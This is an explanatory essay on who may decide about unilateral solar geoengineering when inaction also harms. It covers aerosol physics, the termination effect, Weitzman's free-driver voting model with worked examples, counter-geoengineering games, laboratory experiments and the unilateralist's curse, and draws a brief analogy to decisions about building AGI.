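# Unilateral solar geoengineering and decisions about AGI: who may decide when inaction also harms

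## What solar geoengineering is and why doing nothing also harms

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Governments and scientific bodies often call it solar radiation modification. Researchers have worked mostly on stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. This layer of the atmosphere begins roughly 8 km up at high latitudes and 20 km up in the tropics. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) traces the idea to the 1960s. The idea gained some prominence in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research on it, but stayed on the fringes of climate science for several more years. Nobody has yet tried solar geoengineering on a scale that could change the climate.

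Particles in the stratosphere spread around the globe, so large releases by one country would alter the climate of all the others, whether or not they agreed. But if no one releases them, warming continues, and that also harms people who never agreed to it. Who may decide, and by what procedure, depends partly on what the particles would do and what would happen without them.

### How the particles cool

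The Earth's temperature is stable when the planet absorbs as much energy from sunlight as it emits as infrared radiation. Clouds, particles, gases and the ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight. Greenhouse gases trap some of the outgoing infrared. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing by the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, puts the effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times at about 2.3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet warms in response, over decades to centuries, until it emits enough infrared to restore the balance.

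Aerosol injection would act on the incoming side. About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre on average, counting night and day and all latitudes, so reflecting an extra 0.7% or so would cancel the carbon dioxide term. (This is a global average, which hides a good deal.)

The main evidence that the method works outside computer models comes from volcanoes. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed fine sulphate droplets that scattered sunlight, and the global average temperature dropped by about 0.5 °C before recovering over the next few years. The Royal Society estimates that keeping the planet about 1 °C cooler would take roughly the same amount of sulphur dioxide every year. Yearly doses would cool the planet more than a single eruption because the oceans cool slowly, and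 the particles from one eruption are gone before the surface has fully responded. Estimates of the yearly dose still differ by more than a factor of two.

The particles have to be added regularly because they fall out of the air. Sulphur pollution from power stations lasts days to weeks in the lower atmosphere before it comes down as acid rain. In the stratosphere, particles typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), a podcast interview with Dakota Gruener, who runs the non-profit research organisation Reflective.

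Solar geoengineering is attractive because it could act quickly. Cutting emissions slows the build-up of carbon dioxide but does not remove what is already in the atmosphere, which persists for a very long time. Particles reflect sunlight as soon as they form. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, concludes from past eruptions and a wide range of climate models that planetary-scale injection could start to lower global temperatures within months of beginning. The equipment and infrastructure would have to be developed first, and the Royal Society cites estimates that this would take a decade or more. It adds that instruments would detect the particles within days, but scientists might need decades to detect the change in surface temperature with confidence because natural variability is so large.

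### What it leaves alone and what it might damage

Aerosol injection would not address the cause of the warming. Carbon dioxide would keep accumulating, and the oceans would keep absorbing part of it and becoming more acidic, which harms marine life. But the Royal Society finds robust evidence, mostly from models, that a deployment coordinated across both hemispheres would reduce global warming and, with it, sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall.

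Rainfall is harder to predict. Average global rainfall would fall, and by more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. Regional changes depend on where the particles are injected. In models, injecting them only near the equator or in only one hemisphere causes large shifts in tropical rainfall, and for some regions, certain models project more rainfall while others project less. This matters for who decides, because the uncoordinated deployments that a single country might find easiest could also do the most harm far away. A country that suffered a drought afterwards could not easily prove that the particles caused it, because nobody can observe the climate that would have occurred without them.

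Sulphate particles also speed up the chemical reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. The ozone loss would depend partly on the amount of older ozone-depleting chemicals left in the air, which is falling under international agreements. Acid rain looks like a smaller problem. Based on limited research, the Royal Society expects the sulphur needed for cooling of 1 °C or less to do little extra damage to ecosystems compared with other human sources of sulphur.

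The most distinctive danger is the termination effect, the rapid warming that would follow if large-scale injection stopped suddenly. The particles would fall out within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases would remain, and the climate would return to roughly its unmasked state in one to two decades. If a programme had been masking 1 °C of warming, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1 °C per decade, about two to four times the 0.24 °C per decade now projected for 2025 to 2050. Ecosystems that cannot adapt quickly would suffer most. A gradual phase-out would reduce the harm.

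Nobody can promise that a programme would last long enough to avoid this. Even a limited scheme to lower the peak of a temporary overshoot of 1.5 °C might have to run for more than a century. If net carbon dioxide emissions never reach zero, the yearly dose has to keep growing to hold the temperature steady, and the hidden warming grows with it. Whoever starts a programme is therefore making a commitment on behalf of future governments.

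### The harm of inaction

Inaction, in this debate, means not deploying solar geoengineering while warming continues. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for the British parliament, puts warming at 1.4 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2025 and around 2 °C by 2050 on current emissions. (The Royal Society's figure is lower, 1.24 °C, because it averages over 2015 to 2024.) In September 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme concluded that the world will breach 1.5 °C, the threshold that governments agreed to aim for in Paris in 2015. Even an optimistic scenario built on existing pledges peaks at 1.8 °C, as the Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action to set world on course* (2026) reported. Under policies now in force, warming would peak at about 3.1 °C this century, according to a UN estimate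 cited in the Royal Society's briefing.

Pollution has hidden some warming, so in a sense people have been geoengineering by accident for decades. Roberts estimates that sulphur and other particles in the lower atmosphere cool the planet by around 0.5 °C, with wide uncertainty. As countries replace fossil fuels, these particles will clear and the hidden warming will emerge.

Countries in the Global South are generally among the most vulnerable to climate change. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) refer to threats to the sovereignty and territory of small island states from rising seas. The Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot* (2026), a notice about the September UN report, warns that some losses will be irreversible even if temperatures later come back down, and that many communities may have to move or find other livelihoods.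 In the interview with Roberts, Gruener recalled officials in Bangladesh telling her privately that they expected "potentially hundreds of millions" of displaced people over the coming century. That figure exceeds the country's present population of some 175 million, so it cannot be literally right, but the officials were planning for displacement and wanted digital identity documents that would still work across a border.

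Bangladesh emits well under 1% of the world's carbon dioxide each year. Its citizens had almost no influence over the power stations, cars and factories that caused most of the warming, and people born there in 2040 will have had none. In this sense, warming is also something that some people impose on others without asking.

The harm of inaction is the difference between a warming world without aerosol injection and the same world with it, side effects included. Ocean acidification doesn't count, because it happens either way, and the harm from any droughts that injection would cause must be subtracted. Climate scholars call this a risk-risk comparison. The Royal Society accepts that policymakers may one day judge the risks of deployment to be the smaller ones, but it also says that quantifying them is difficult at present and often involves value judgements. The harm of inaction is therefore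 large and probably real, but its size in this strict sense is unknown, and it doesn't settle who would be entitled to act.

### Research and government positions in 2026

Funding for solar geoengineering is small but growing fast. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology counts about $340 million of research funding worldwide from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), an analysis by a media site devoted to the subject, counts $267 million through 2025, a third of it from governments. The gap is probably partly because SRM360 leaves out projects on related ideas, such as thickening sea ice, and organisations that devote only a small part of their work to the subject. By SRM360's count, spending in 2021–2025 was 11 times that of 2011–2015, and funders have committed a further $154 million from 2026 onwards. By comparison, philanthropies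 gave about $15 billion to cutting emissions in 2024 alone.

More than 99% of the money has come from the Global North. The US-Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $75 million, or 28% of all the funding that SRM360 could identify. It intends to patent a particle and sell its technology to governments. Talati, who sits on the committee that oversees British outdoor experiments, criticised the company in December 2025 for publishing no peer-reviewed research and working without outside oversight.

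The United Kingdom has the largest public programme. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on 22 research teams, whose work includes five small outdoor experiments, and a second agency has a £10 million modelling programme. The British government says it does not favour deployment and has no plans for it. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, called for a moratorium on deployment and full application of the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protecting people from a serious danger. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by October the EU was offering €35 million for research on how to detect a deployment and trace it to its source. In the United States, many state legislatures introduced bills between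 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

According to a summary of a May 2026 working paper from the United Nations Environment Programme, current knowledge does not support solar radiation modification as a viable response to climate change. De Richter (2026), in *UNEP*, circulated the summary to a geoengineering mailing list. Governments have twice proposed resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly but adopted neither, as Lazard notes, and no binding international framework deals specifically with it.

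### Deployment by one actor, by an outlaw and by a few

Without such a framework, someone could deploy without general agreement, and people use several words for this interchangeably. Deployment is unilateral when one actor proceeds without the agreement of the others it affects. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard example, in which a country frustrated with the pace of climate negotiations starts injecting sulphate by itself, which low costs might make possible. The country might not be breaking any law, and other governments may not have objected beforehand.

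In rogue deployment, the actor also goes ahead against the law or against opposition that others have plainly stated. The nearest real case is Make Sunsets, an American start-up that, as Mathur describes, has launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" for them. The company reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes, less than a hundred-millionth of what Pinatubo emitted and too little to count as deployment in any climatic sense. The US Environmental Protection Agency was still examining whether it had authority to respond if the releases grew. A company that released millions of tonnes, against a legal ban or the moratorium that European governments want, would be a rogue deployer. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain that kind of control.

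Deployment by a small coalition falls between deployment by one actor and deployment by the whole world. No such coalition exists, but half a dozen hot or low-lying countries, some north of the equator and some south, could sign a treaty and share the cost of a fleet. To everyone outside the treaty, this would look much like unilateral deployment, since nobody asked them. But several governments would have to be convinced, so one leader's error of judgement would be less likely to decide the outcome. Members in both hemispheres could also spread the injections widely enough to avoid the worst shifts in tropical rainfall.

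### Why the comparison with AGI arises

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The debate over whether to build it resembles the debate over solar geoengineering. Advocates argue that people will die because of delay, since AGI could speed up the search for cures and relieve poverty, and that those people have not agreed to wait. Opponents argue that a system its makers cannot control could injure or kill people everywhere, who have not agreed to that risk either. If both arguments have some merit, then building AGI and preventing it each harm people whom nobody consulted, as deploying aerosols and withholding them do. Writers on climate policy already cite AI as a warning. Talati points out that AI spread around the world before any shared system of governance existed, and argues that there is still a narrow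 window to do better with solar geoengineering. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* welcomes the EU's call for a moratorium for the same reason, because Europe let private investment in AI run ahead of the rules. AI policy may also be able to learn from geoengineering, whose scholars have been drafting principles about who should decide, and how, since 2009.

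## The free-driver problem, or why the most eager country sets the level

Economists usually treat climate change as a free-rider problem. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage around the world. The cut is worth making for the world as a whole, but if the country suffers 2% of that damage, it saves itself only $4. It does better to spend nothing and benefit from other countries' cuts. If most governments reason like this, the world cuts its emissions too little.

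Solar geoengineering may be so cheap, compared with cutting emissions, that the country most eager for cooling would pay for all of it. Other countries would have to live with its choice, and the world could end up with too much cooling rather than too little. This is an example of the free-driver problem, in which an action costs so little that whoever wants the most of it sets the level for everyone.

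The idea predates the term "free driver", which was coined by the economists Martin Weitzman, who taught at Harvard, and Gernot Wagner. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1996 that the low cost of geoengineering reverses the usual climate problem. Another economist, Scott Barrett, drew attention to the costs in 2008 in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*. Weitzman circulated a formal model of the problem in 2012 and published it three years later. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and much of the later research either builds on it or disputes it.

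### Weitzman's model

Weitzman imagines a future in which warming has gone far enough that some countries want solar geoengineering and others don't. Each country has a preferred level, *x*, which could be measured in tonnes of sulphate per year. A country that suffers badly from heat might have a high *x*, and one that fears for its monsoon might have an *x* of zero. The actual level, *y*, is the same for every country.

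If the level *y* is above a country's own *x*, each of its citizens loses λ(*y* − *x*). If it is below, each citizen loses (1 − λ)(*x* − *y*). The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the weight of excess relative to shortfall. With λ = 3/4, each citizen loses 0.75 per unit of excess and 0.25 per unit of shortfall, so excess is three times as harmful.

Weitzman works with a λ above 1/2. He compares the decision to a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, and suggests that overdoing geoengineering is likewise worse than underdoing it. He admits that the reverse could hold in some scenarios. (The word "mistake" is slightly misleading, because nobody in the model misjudges anything. The countries simply want different things. Errors of judgement among well-meaning actors would be a separate source of trouble.)

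If no authority exists and adding particles costs nothing, the country that wants the most keeps adding them until the level reaches its own *x*. A country that wants less can only add none, because Weitzman assumes that nobody can easily undo the cooling. The outcome is therefore the highest level that any country prefers. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no country could do better by changing only its own choice.

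The best level overall, in Weitzman's sense, minimizes the sum of all citizens' losses. If the level rises slightly, people who already have as much cooling as they want each lose λ per unit, and everyone else gains 1 − λ per unit. When a share *F* of people already have enough, the average loss changes by λ*F* − (1 − λ)(1 − *F*), or *F* − (1 − λ), per unit. Raising the level therefore helps until *F* reaches 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, the best level is the lowest one that gives a quarter of the world's people as much cooling as they want.

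### A vote that reaches the best level

Weitzman's main result concerns a voting rule in which a proposal to raise the level needs a share λ of the votes and a proposal to lower it needs only 1 − λ. He proves that a level is stable under this rule, meaning that no proposal to change it can pass, exactly when it minimises the total loss. The proof uses the same arithmetic as above. At the best level, no more than a share λ of voters want more cooling and no more than 1 − λ want less, so (leaving ties aside) neither side has the votes to change it. When λ is 1/2, this becomes the theorem that majority voting settles on the median voter's preference.

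The rule also gives countries no reason to exaggerate. If the world averaged countries' stated preferences, a country that wanted a level of 10 could claim to want 50 and pull the average up. Under Weitzman's rule it would gain nothing by this, because its vote already counts for every increase up to 10.

He "somewhat arbitrarily" proposes λ = 3/4 for the real world, though a more cautious person might choose 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. A kind of general assembly would vote on the level, with votes in proportion to population. Raising the level would take three quarters of the votes, and a quarter would be enough to lower it again. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that broke them, and a court would settle disputes.

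A minority of one quarter can overrule the majority because a person with too much cooling loses three times as much per unit as a person with too little. One person with too much cooling therefore balances three with too little.

### Two worked examples

Take five countries with equal populations and λ = 3/4. Their preferred levels are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so four of them want little or no geoengineering and one wants a lot. (The numbers are invented, and losses are per citizen, added up over the five countries.)

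If every country is free to act, the eager country sets the level at 10. The other four then have excesses of 10, 9, 8 and 7, which add up to 34 units and a total loss of 34 × 0.75 = 25.5. If nobody deploys anything, the shortfalls are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the total loss is 16 × 0.25 = 4. In this example, unilateral deployment causes more than six times the loss of inaction.

If the five countries vote instead, starting from zero, four of them (80%) support raising the level to 1, so it passes. Only three (60%) support going on to 2, which fails. One country (20%) supports returning to 0, which is less than the quarter required, so the level stays at 1. One country has an excess of 1 and three have shortfalls of 1, 2 and 9, so the total loss is 0.75 + 3 = 3.75. This is far lower than the loss under the free driver and only slightly lower than the loss from doing nothing.

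In a hotter world, the same five countries might prefer 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The free driver again sets the level at 10, but the others now get only 4, 3, 2 and 1 units more than they want, and the total loss is 7.5. Inaction leaves a total shortfall of 40 units, for a loss of 10. One country setting the level for everyone is now better for the world than nobody acting. But a vote would settle on 7, with a loss of only 2.25.

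Unilateral deployment beats inaction, in total, when the average preferred level is higher than λ times the highest one. With λ = 3/4, countries must on average want more than three quarters as much cooling as the most eager country does. The threshold in both examples is 7.5 and the averages are 3.2 and 8, so unilateral deployment beats inaction only in the second.

The same test works for each country separately. In the second example, the countries that want 8, 9 and 10 are better off with the free driver than with inaction, while those that want 6 and 7 are worse off. When Weitzman writes that only the free driver wins and everyone else loses, he is comparing each country's outcome with its own ideal. He accepts in a footnote that society might still be better off at the free driver's level than at zero. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz,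 2019) points out that an individual country may find the cooling excessive and still prefer it to none. So a government that complains of too much cooling has not shown that it would be better off without any.

### How much depends on the assumptions

So far every country has been assumed to have the same λ. If λ differs, a vote can leave the world worse off than doing nothing. Suppose that in the first example the country that wants no geoengineering is prone to drought, and loses 3 for each unit of excess instead of 0.75. Its preferred level is still 0, so every vote goes as before and the level still settles at 1. But the total loss is now 6, compared with 4 for inaction, because the votes show only whether each country wants more or less geoengineering and not how much it stands to lose.

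A vote can also produce a worse result than the free driver. Suppose the eager country is a low-lying one that loses 5 for each unit of shortfall, twenty times as much as the others. The total loss is 46.5 at the voted level of 1 and 25.5, the lowest total possible, at the free driver's level of 10. The most eager country may be the most eager because it has the most to lose, and then letting it set the level could be the least bad outcome. But the difference has to be extreme, because the free driver's level is best only if the low-lying country loses more than 3 per unit, twelve times as much as the others.

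Weitzman doesn't claim to have a strong foundation for equal slopes. He defends them because they give a sharp result that others can start from, which seems fair for a paper he calls exploratory.

The choice of λ matters even more, because it amounts to an assumption about how bad inaction is. If the preferences stay at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 but shortfall is three times as bad as excess, then λ = 1/4. The total loss is 12 under inaction, 8.5 at the free driver's level, and 6.75 at the best level, which is 3. Nobody's preferred level has changed, but unilateral deployment has gone from being much worse than inaction to being better. The voting rule would also reverse, so that raising the level would take a quarter of the votes and lowering it three quarters. Weitzman's case for λ above 1/2 is mostly the analogy with the trial, plus a sense that too much geoengineering is more dangerous than too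 little. Someone who thinks the greater danger is warming that geoengineering doesn't offset can accept the theorem and draw the opposite conclusion about who should have the veto.

If votes are weighted by population, India and China, with about 35% of the world's people, could together block any increase and push through any reduction. Small island states would have less than 1% of the votes between them. Weitzman leaves the weights open in the theory and suggests population only as an example, but any other choice would count some people's losses more than others'.

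His theorem also assumes that countries disagree only about how much cooling they want. Real countries would also disagree about where to inject the particles, since this affects where the rain falls, and the theorem doesn't cover that. The model also leaves out the harm from changing the level too quickly. If a drought led the country that wanted a level of 1 to want 0 instead, two of the five countries would want to end the programme, and their 40% of the votes would be more than enough to end it. Switching off a large programme quickly would bring on the termination effect, so a real assembly would need a rule about how fast the level may fall.

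Nothing in the model forces countries to take part in the vote. The eager country in the first example loses 2.25 (nine units of shortfall) under the vote and nothing by acting alone, so it would gain nothing by joining. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, object that Weitzman explains neither how countries would come to agree on such a rule nor what could be done about those that stayed outside. On why a country would sign up, Weitzman himself writes, "I do not have a good answer to this question", and asks what the alternatives are. He does see one advantage over emissions treaties, since countries would not have to begin by arguing over who pays for what.

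Payment might still persuade the free driver to cooperate. In the first example, moving from 10 to 1 saves the other four countries 24 and leaves the eager one 2.25 worse off, so they could compensate it ten times over and still come out about even. Bakalova and Belaia (2023) studied this kind of bargain in a more general model and found that the other countries would generally gain enough from restraint to pay off the free drivers, according to the review *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024). But they might not actually pay. Heyen and colleagues leave side payments out of their own model because voters often find them unacceptable.

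### Coalitions that keep others out

In Weitzman's model, any country can act, however small. But in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz think it unlikely that a small actor could keep up a programme that harmed much of the world without the harmed powers stepping in. So in their game, only a coalition with enough power can deploy, where power might mean population, economic output or military strength. The players are world regions that want to return their temperature and rainfall to the levels of the first decade of this century, and the effects on each region come from climate models.

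In this model, the coalitions that form are as small as they can be while still holding enough power. A geoengineering coalition costs its members nothing to run and gives them control of the world's temperature, so outsiders want to join. But each new member brings its own preferred climate and moves the compromise further from what the existing members want, so a coalition that is already strong enough has no reason to admit anyone else. Emissions treaties have the reverse problem, because their members want everyone to join and outsiders prefer to stay out and save the money.

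Suppose that any three of the five countries in the first example are together strong enough to act. The countries that want 1, 2 and 3 could settle on a level of 2 and leave out both the country that wants none and the country that wants 10. With λ = 3/4, the total loss would be 4.5, which is a little worse than inaction and much better than free driving. So a power threshold can restrain the most eager country without giving every country a say.

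Finus and Furini question the assumption that outsiders cannot deploy, which they argue removes the free-driver problem from the model by definition. They have a point, though Ricke and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that harmed powers would intervene. The disagreement is about what real governments could do to stop one another, and more game theory will not settle it.

In the model by Ricke and colleagues, bargaining restarts every ten years. Heyen and Lehtomaa (2021) modeled three countries that look further ahead. If any country may deploy alone, the free driver eventually sets the level, as Weitzman predicted. If deployment takes a majority, the two countries that want the least cooling may temporarily accept a worse outcome to form a coalition that can block the third.

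### Fighting cooling with warming

Weitzman assumes that nobody can undo the cooling. If anyone could do so for free, he says, the model would have no defined outcome. But countries might develop ways of reversing solar geoengineering at a price, which researchers call counter-geoengineering. They could try to neutralise the particles, perhaps by releasing a base that reacts with the sulphate, or release a powerful greenhouse gas to warm the planet back up. Neither technology exists yet. Parker and colleagues suggested in 2018 that having one might deter a free driver, since it would gain little from cooling that its neighbours were ready to cancel.

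Heyen and colleagues built a fuller model to test this. Two countries each choose how much to cool or warm the planet. Each pays for its own intervention, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Each also suffers climate damage that rises with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it prefers. Before choosing, the countries can sign either a moratorium, which bans all intervention, or a deployment treaty, under which they choose the level that is best for them jointly.

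Because deployment now has a cost, free riding returns. If the two countries want similar temperatures, both cool the planet, and each relies on the other to do more of the cooling. Free driving begins only when their preferred temperatures are far enough apart. With Heyen and colleagues' estimates of damage and cost, and if the countries want 2.1 °C of cooling on average, the threshold is a gap of about 0.8 °C. That gap is small, since a hot country and a cold one could easily differ by several degrees.

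Suppose a hot country wants 3.6 °C of cooling and a cooler one wants 0.6 °C. The formulas of Heyen and colleagues then give the following results. Losses are in billions of dollars and include the cost of the intervention, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

| Outcome | Hot country | Cooler country | Net cooling | Loss, hot country | Loss, cooler country | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
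| Deployment treaty | cools by 0.9 °C | cools by 0.9 °C | 1.9 °C | 30 | 18 | 49 |
| Free driving | cools by 2.5 °C | does nothing | 2.5 °C | 37 | 31 | 68 |
| Moratorium | does nothing | does nothing | 0 °C | 116 | 3 | 120 |
| Both act, with counter-geoengineering | cools by 4.1 °C | warms by 2.4 °C | 1.7 °C | 102 | 34 | 136 |

Heyen and colleagues call the last row a climate clash. Net cooling is closer to the best level than under free driving, but the two countries spend heavily to counteract each other. Even the cooler country, which can now fight back, ends up slightly worse off than when it could not. Without a treaty, counter-geoengineering removes the free driver but leaves the two countries worse off in total.

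The hope is that the prospect of a clash would make the free driver negotiate. In this case the threat isn't needed, because both countries already prefer the deployment treaty to free driving. The threat matters when their preferences are further apart. If the hot country wants 5.1 °C of cooling and the other wants 0.9 °C of warming, the hot country loses 74 by free driving and would lose 97 under the deployment treaty, so it refuses to sign. If the other country can fight back, the hot country would lose 326 in a clash and will accept either treaty.

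But the other country much prefers the moratorium, and the hot country much prefers joint deployment. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium wins such disagreements, because doing nothing is a natural fallback and because people may judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful omission. The deterrent then works, but the world gains almost nothing from it, since the total loss is 241, compared with 246 under free driving and 170 under the deployment treaty. If joint deployment won instead, the gain would be large. Much of the case for counter-geoengineering as a deterrent therefore depends on which option is assumed to win.

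Heyen and colleagues extended the model to seven countries, one of them far more eager than the rest, and found the same pattern. Bas and Mahajan (2020) added the possibility of war and the difficulty of telling whether somebody has been tampering with the climate. According to Heyen and Tavoni, patient countries in that model can keep up cooperation by answering each violation in kind, but poor monitoring may undermine it. Finus and Furini call the scenarios that Heyen and colleagues analyse "a bit far-fetched, a mix of science fiction and war games". That is a reasonable criticism of the technology, which nobody has built, but a weaker one of the logic, since governments could retaliate against a free driver in other ways, such as trade sanctions.

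### Free driving in the laboratory

No country has acted as a free driver, so the only direct tests are games played for small amounts of money. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them into teams of two, with each team representing a country. The instructions never mentioned climate. In every round, each team received 150 units of money and decided how much to "produce". Production cost 4 per unit, and a team lost 10 for every unit by which the group's total production missed that team's target, which was 2, 6 or 10.

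In groups of six teams, two with each target, theory predicts that the teams with a target of 10 will produce 10 units in total and that the other teams will produce nothing. The average total was 9.8. The group would have earned the most at a total of 6, and it earned 82% of that maximum, compared with a predicted 87%. Teams with the highest target earned on average about 65% more than teams with the lowest.

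The loss is modest partly because, in this design, a unit of excess hurts a team as much as a unit of shortfall. If excess had hurt three times as much as shortfall, as in Weitzman's proposal, the best total would have been 2, and a total of 10 would have looked far worse.

The researchers then let other groups produce negative amounts, so that teams could cancel one another's production. The average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but the total was 6 in only 4.4% of cases. It was zero or lower in about 23% and 15 or more in about 16%. Earnings fell to 34% of what was possible, half of what theory predicted. Spending on production and cancellation accounted for 22 of the missing 66 percentage points, and missing the target accounted for the rest.

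Abatayo and colleagues suggest that many teams avoided extreme moves to prevent escalation, which made the total harder for others to predict. Losses from mispredicting it shrank as the teams gained experience but never disappeared. They were much smaller in pairs, where each team had only one opponent to predict. Real climate decisions would involve many more than six players, and the feedback would be far slower and noisier than a number on a screen.

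The experiment is good evidence that people follow the free-driver incentive when they face it. It doesn't show that governments face it, because the design left out sanctions, treaties and military threats, as the researchers acknowledge. The sample is also small when counted by group, since each version of the game had six groups of six teams.

Heyen and Tavoni describe an experiment in which Ghidoni and colleagues (2023) added side payments to the same kind of game. In one version, any team could promise to pay another for producing a certain amount. In a simpler version, which the researchers called a treaty, the teams that wanted the most could receive promises but not make them. In theory, both versions allow the group to reach the best outcome. In practice, the treaty version held production down and raised earnings more than the first, but many promises were too small to be worth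 accepting, and the groups fell short of the best outcome. So free drivers may be open to payment, but others can easily offer them too little.

### What the prospect of cooling does to emissions

All of these games treat the amount of warming as given, but real governments would be choosing how much to cut emissions at the same time. Finus and Furini model identical countries that first decide whether to join an emissions treaty, then how much to cut, and finally whether to deploy. In their model, deployment harms every country except the one that deploys. It becomes less attractive as total cuts grow, and past a certain point no country wants it.

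The threat of deployment can hold a treaty together. Members cut emissions enough to make deployment pointless, but if one left, total cuts would fall below that point and someone would deploy. The harm from deployment must be large enough to deter members from leaving, but if it is too large, the threat isn't credible, because the remaining members would do better to make up the missing cuts themselves. Finus and Furini conclude that a treaty with many members could sustain itself between those two limits. But the countries in their model are all alike, so none is the most eager, and the conflict over temperature behind Weitzman's result cannot arise.

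Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to the prospect of cooling in this way. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, ran a game in which participants could cooperate on cutting emissions, and varied how well solar geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Participants generally cooperated more on cuts when geoengineering was available. Those vulnerable to its side effects cut more to reduce its role, which is a way to restrain a free driver without an assembly or releasing particles of one's own. But those who stood to gain the most from geoengineering tended to cut less, and cuts fell significantly as the technology became more effective and predictable.

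## The unilateralist's curse, or why the most optimistic judge decides

The countries in Weitzman's model want different things. But one country might also impose cooling on the rest when all governments want what is best for the world and disagree only about whether cooling would achieve it.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Each nation considers the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost 1 °C. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of many well-meaning actors can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefit decides, so the action happens too often.

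The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When several firms bid for an oil field using rough estimates of how much oil it contains, the firm with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated and paid too much.

### The model

Suppose an action has a true value to the world, V*, which is positive if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows V*. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. If V* is negative, an actor rightly declines when its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N actors decline with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

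Let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let V* be −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. A single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that someone goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

The judges in the larger group are no worse than the others, and none of them is biased towards action. But only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of twenty is on average about 1.9 too high. If the true value is −1, the highest estimate will therefore average nearly +0.9. Even if the action is twice as harmful (V* = −2), at least one of the twenty will go ahead 37% of the time.

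A country that alone votes yes against nineteen others could use the split to estimate V*. In this model, one yes out of twenty is the expected result if V* is about −1.6. If the other governments are as competent and judged the question independently, their nineteen refusals are strong evidence that the lone country is wrong.

The 97% figure depends on the strong assumption that the twenty judges' errors are independent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that real actors are likely to share some of their information. Governments would probably rely on many of the same climate models. If all twenty made exactly the same error, the chance that any would go ahead would be 16%, the same as for a single judge. If half the variance of each error came from a shared source, the chance would be about 65%. So 97% is probably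 too high for geoengineering, but the curse remains even when judges share a good deal of information.

Bostrom and his co-authors also give historical cases. In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, which then had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin partly wanted something to hunt, so he fits the model only loosely. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent case, in which a single team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome, although other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk.

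### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

The curse and Weitzman's free-driver problem can look the same, because in both one country cools the planet while most others object. But if all the governments had the right information, they would agree under the curse and still disagree in the free-driver problem.

A real government could be in both positions. Weitzman's possible deployers include Bangladesh, which is at risk of flooding from melting ice sheets. Suppose such a country would gain 3 (in arbitrary units) from a programme that harms the rest of the world by 5, for a total of −2. Its scientists underestimate the droughts abroad and put the harm to others at 1, so the government sincerely believes that the world will gain 2.

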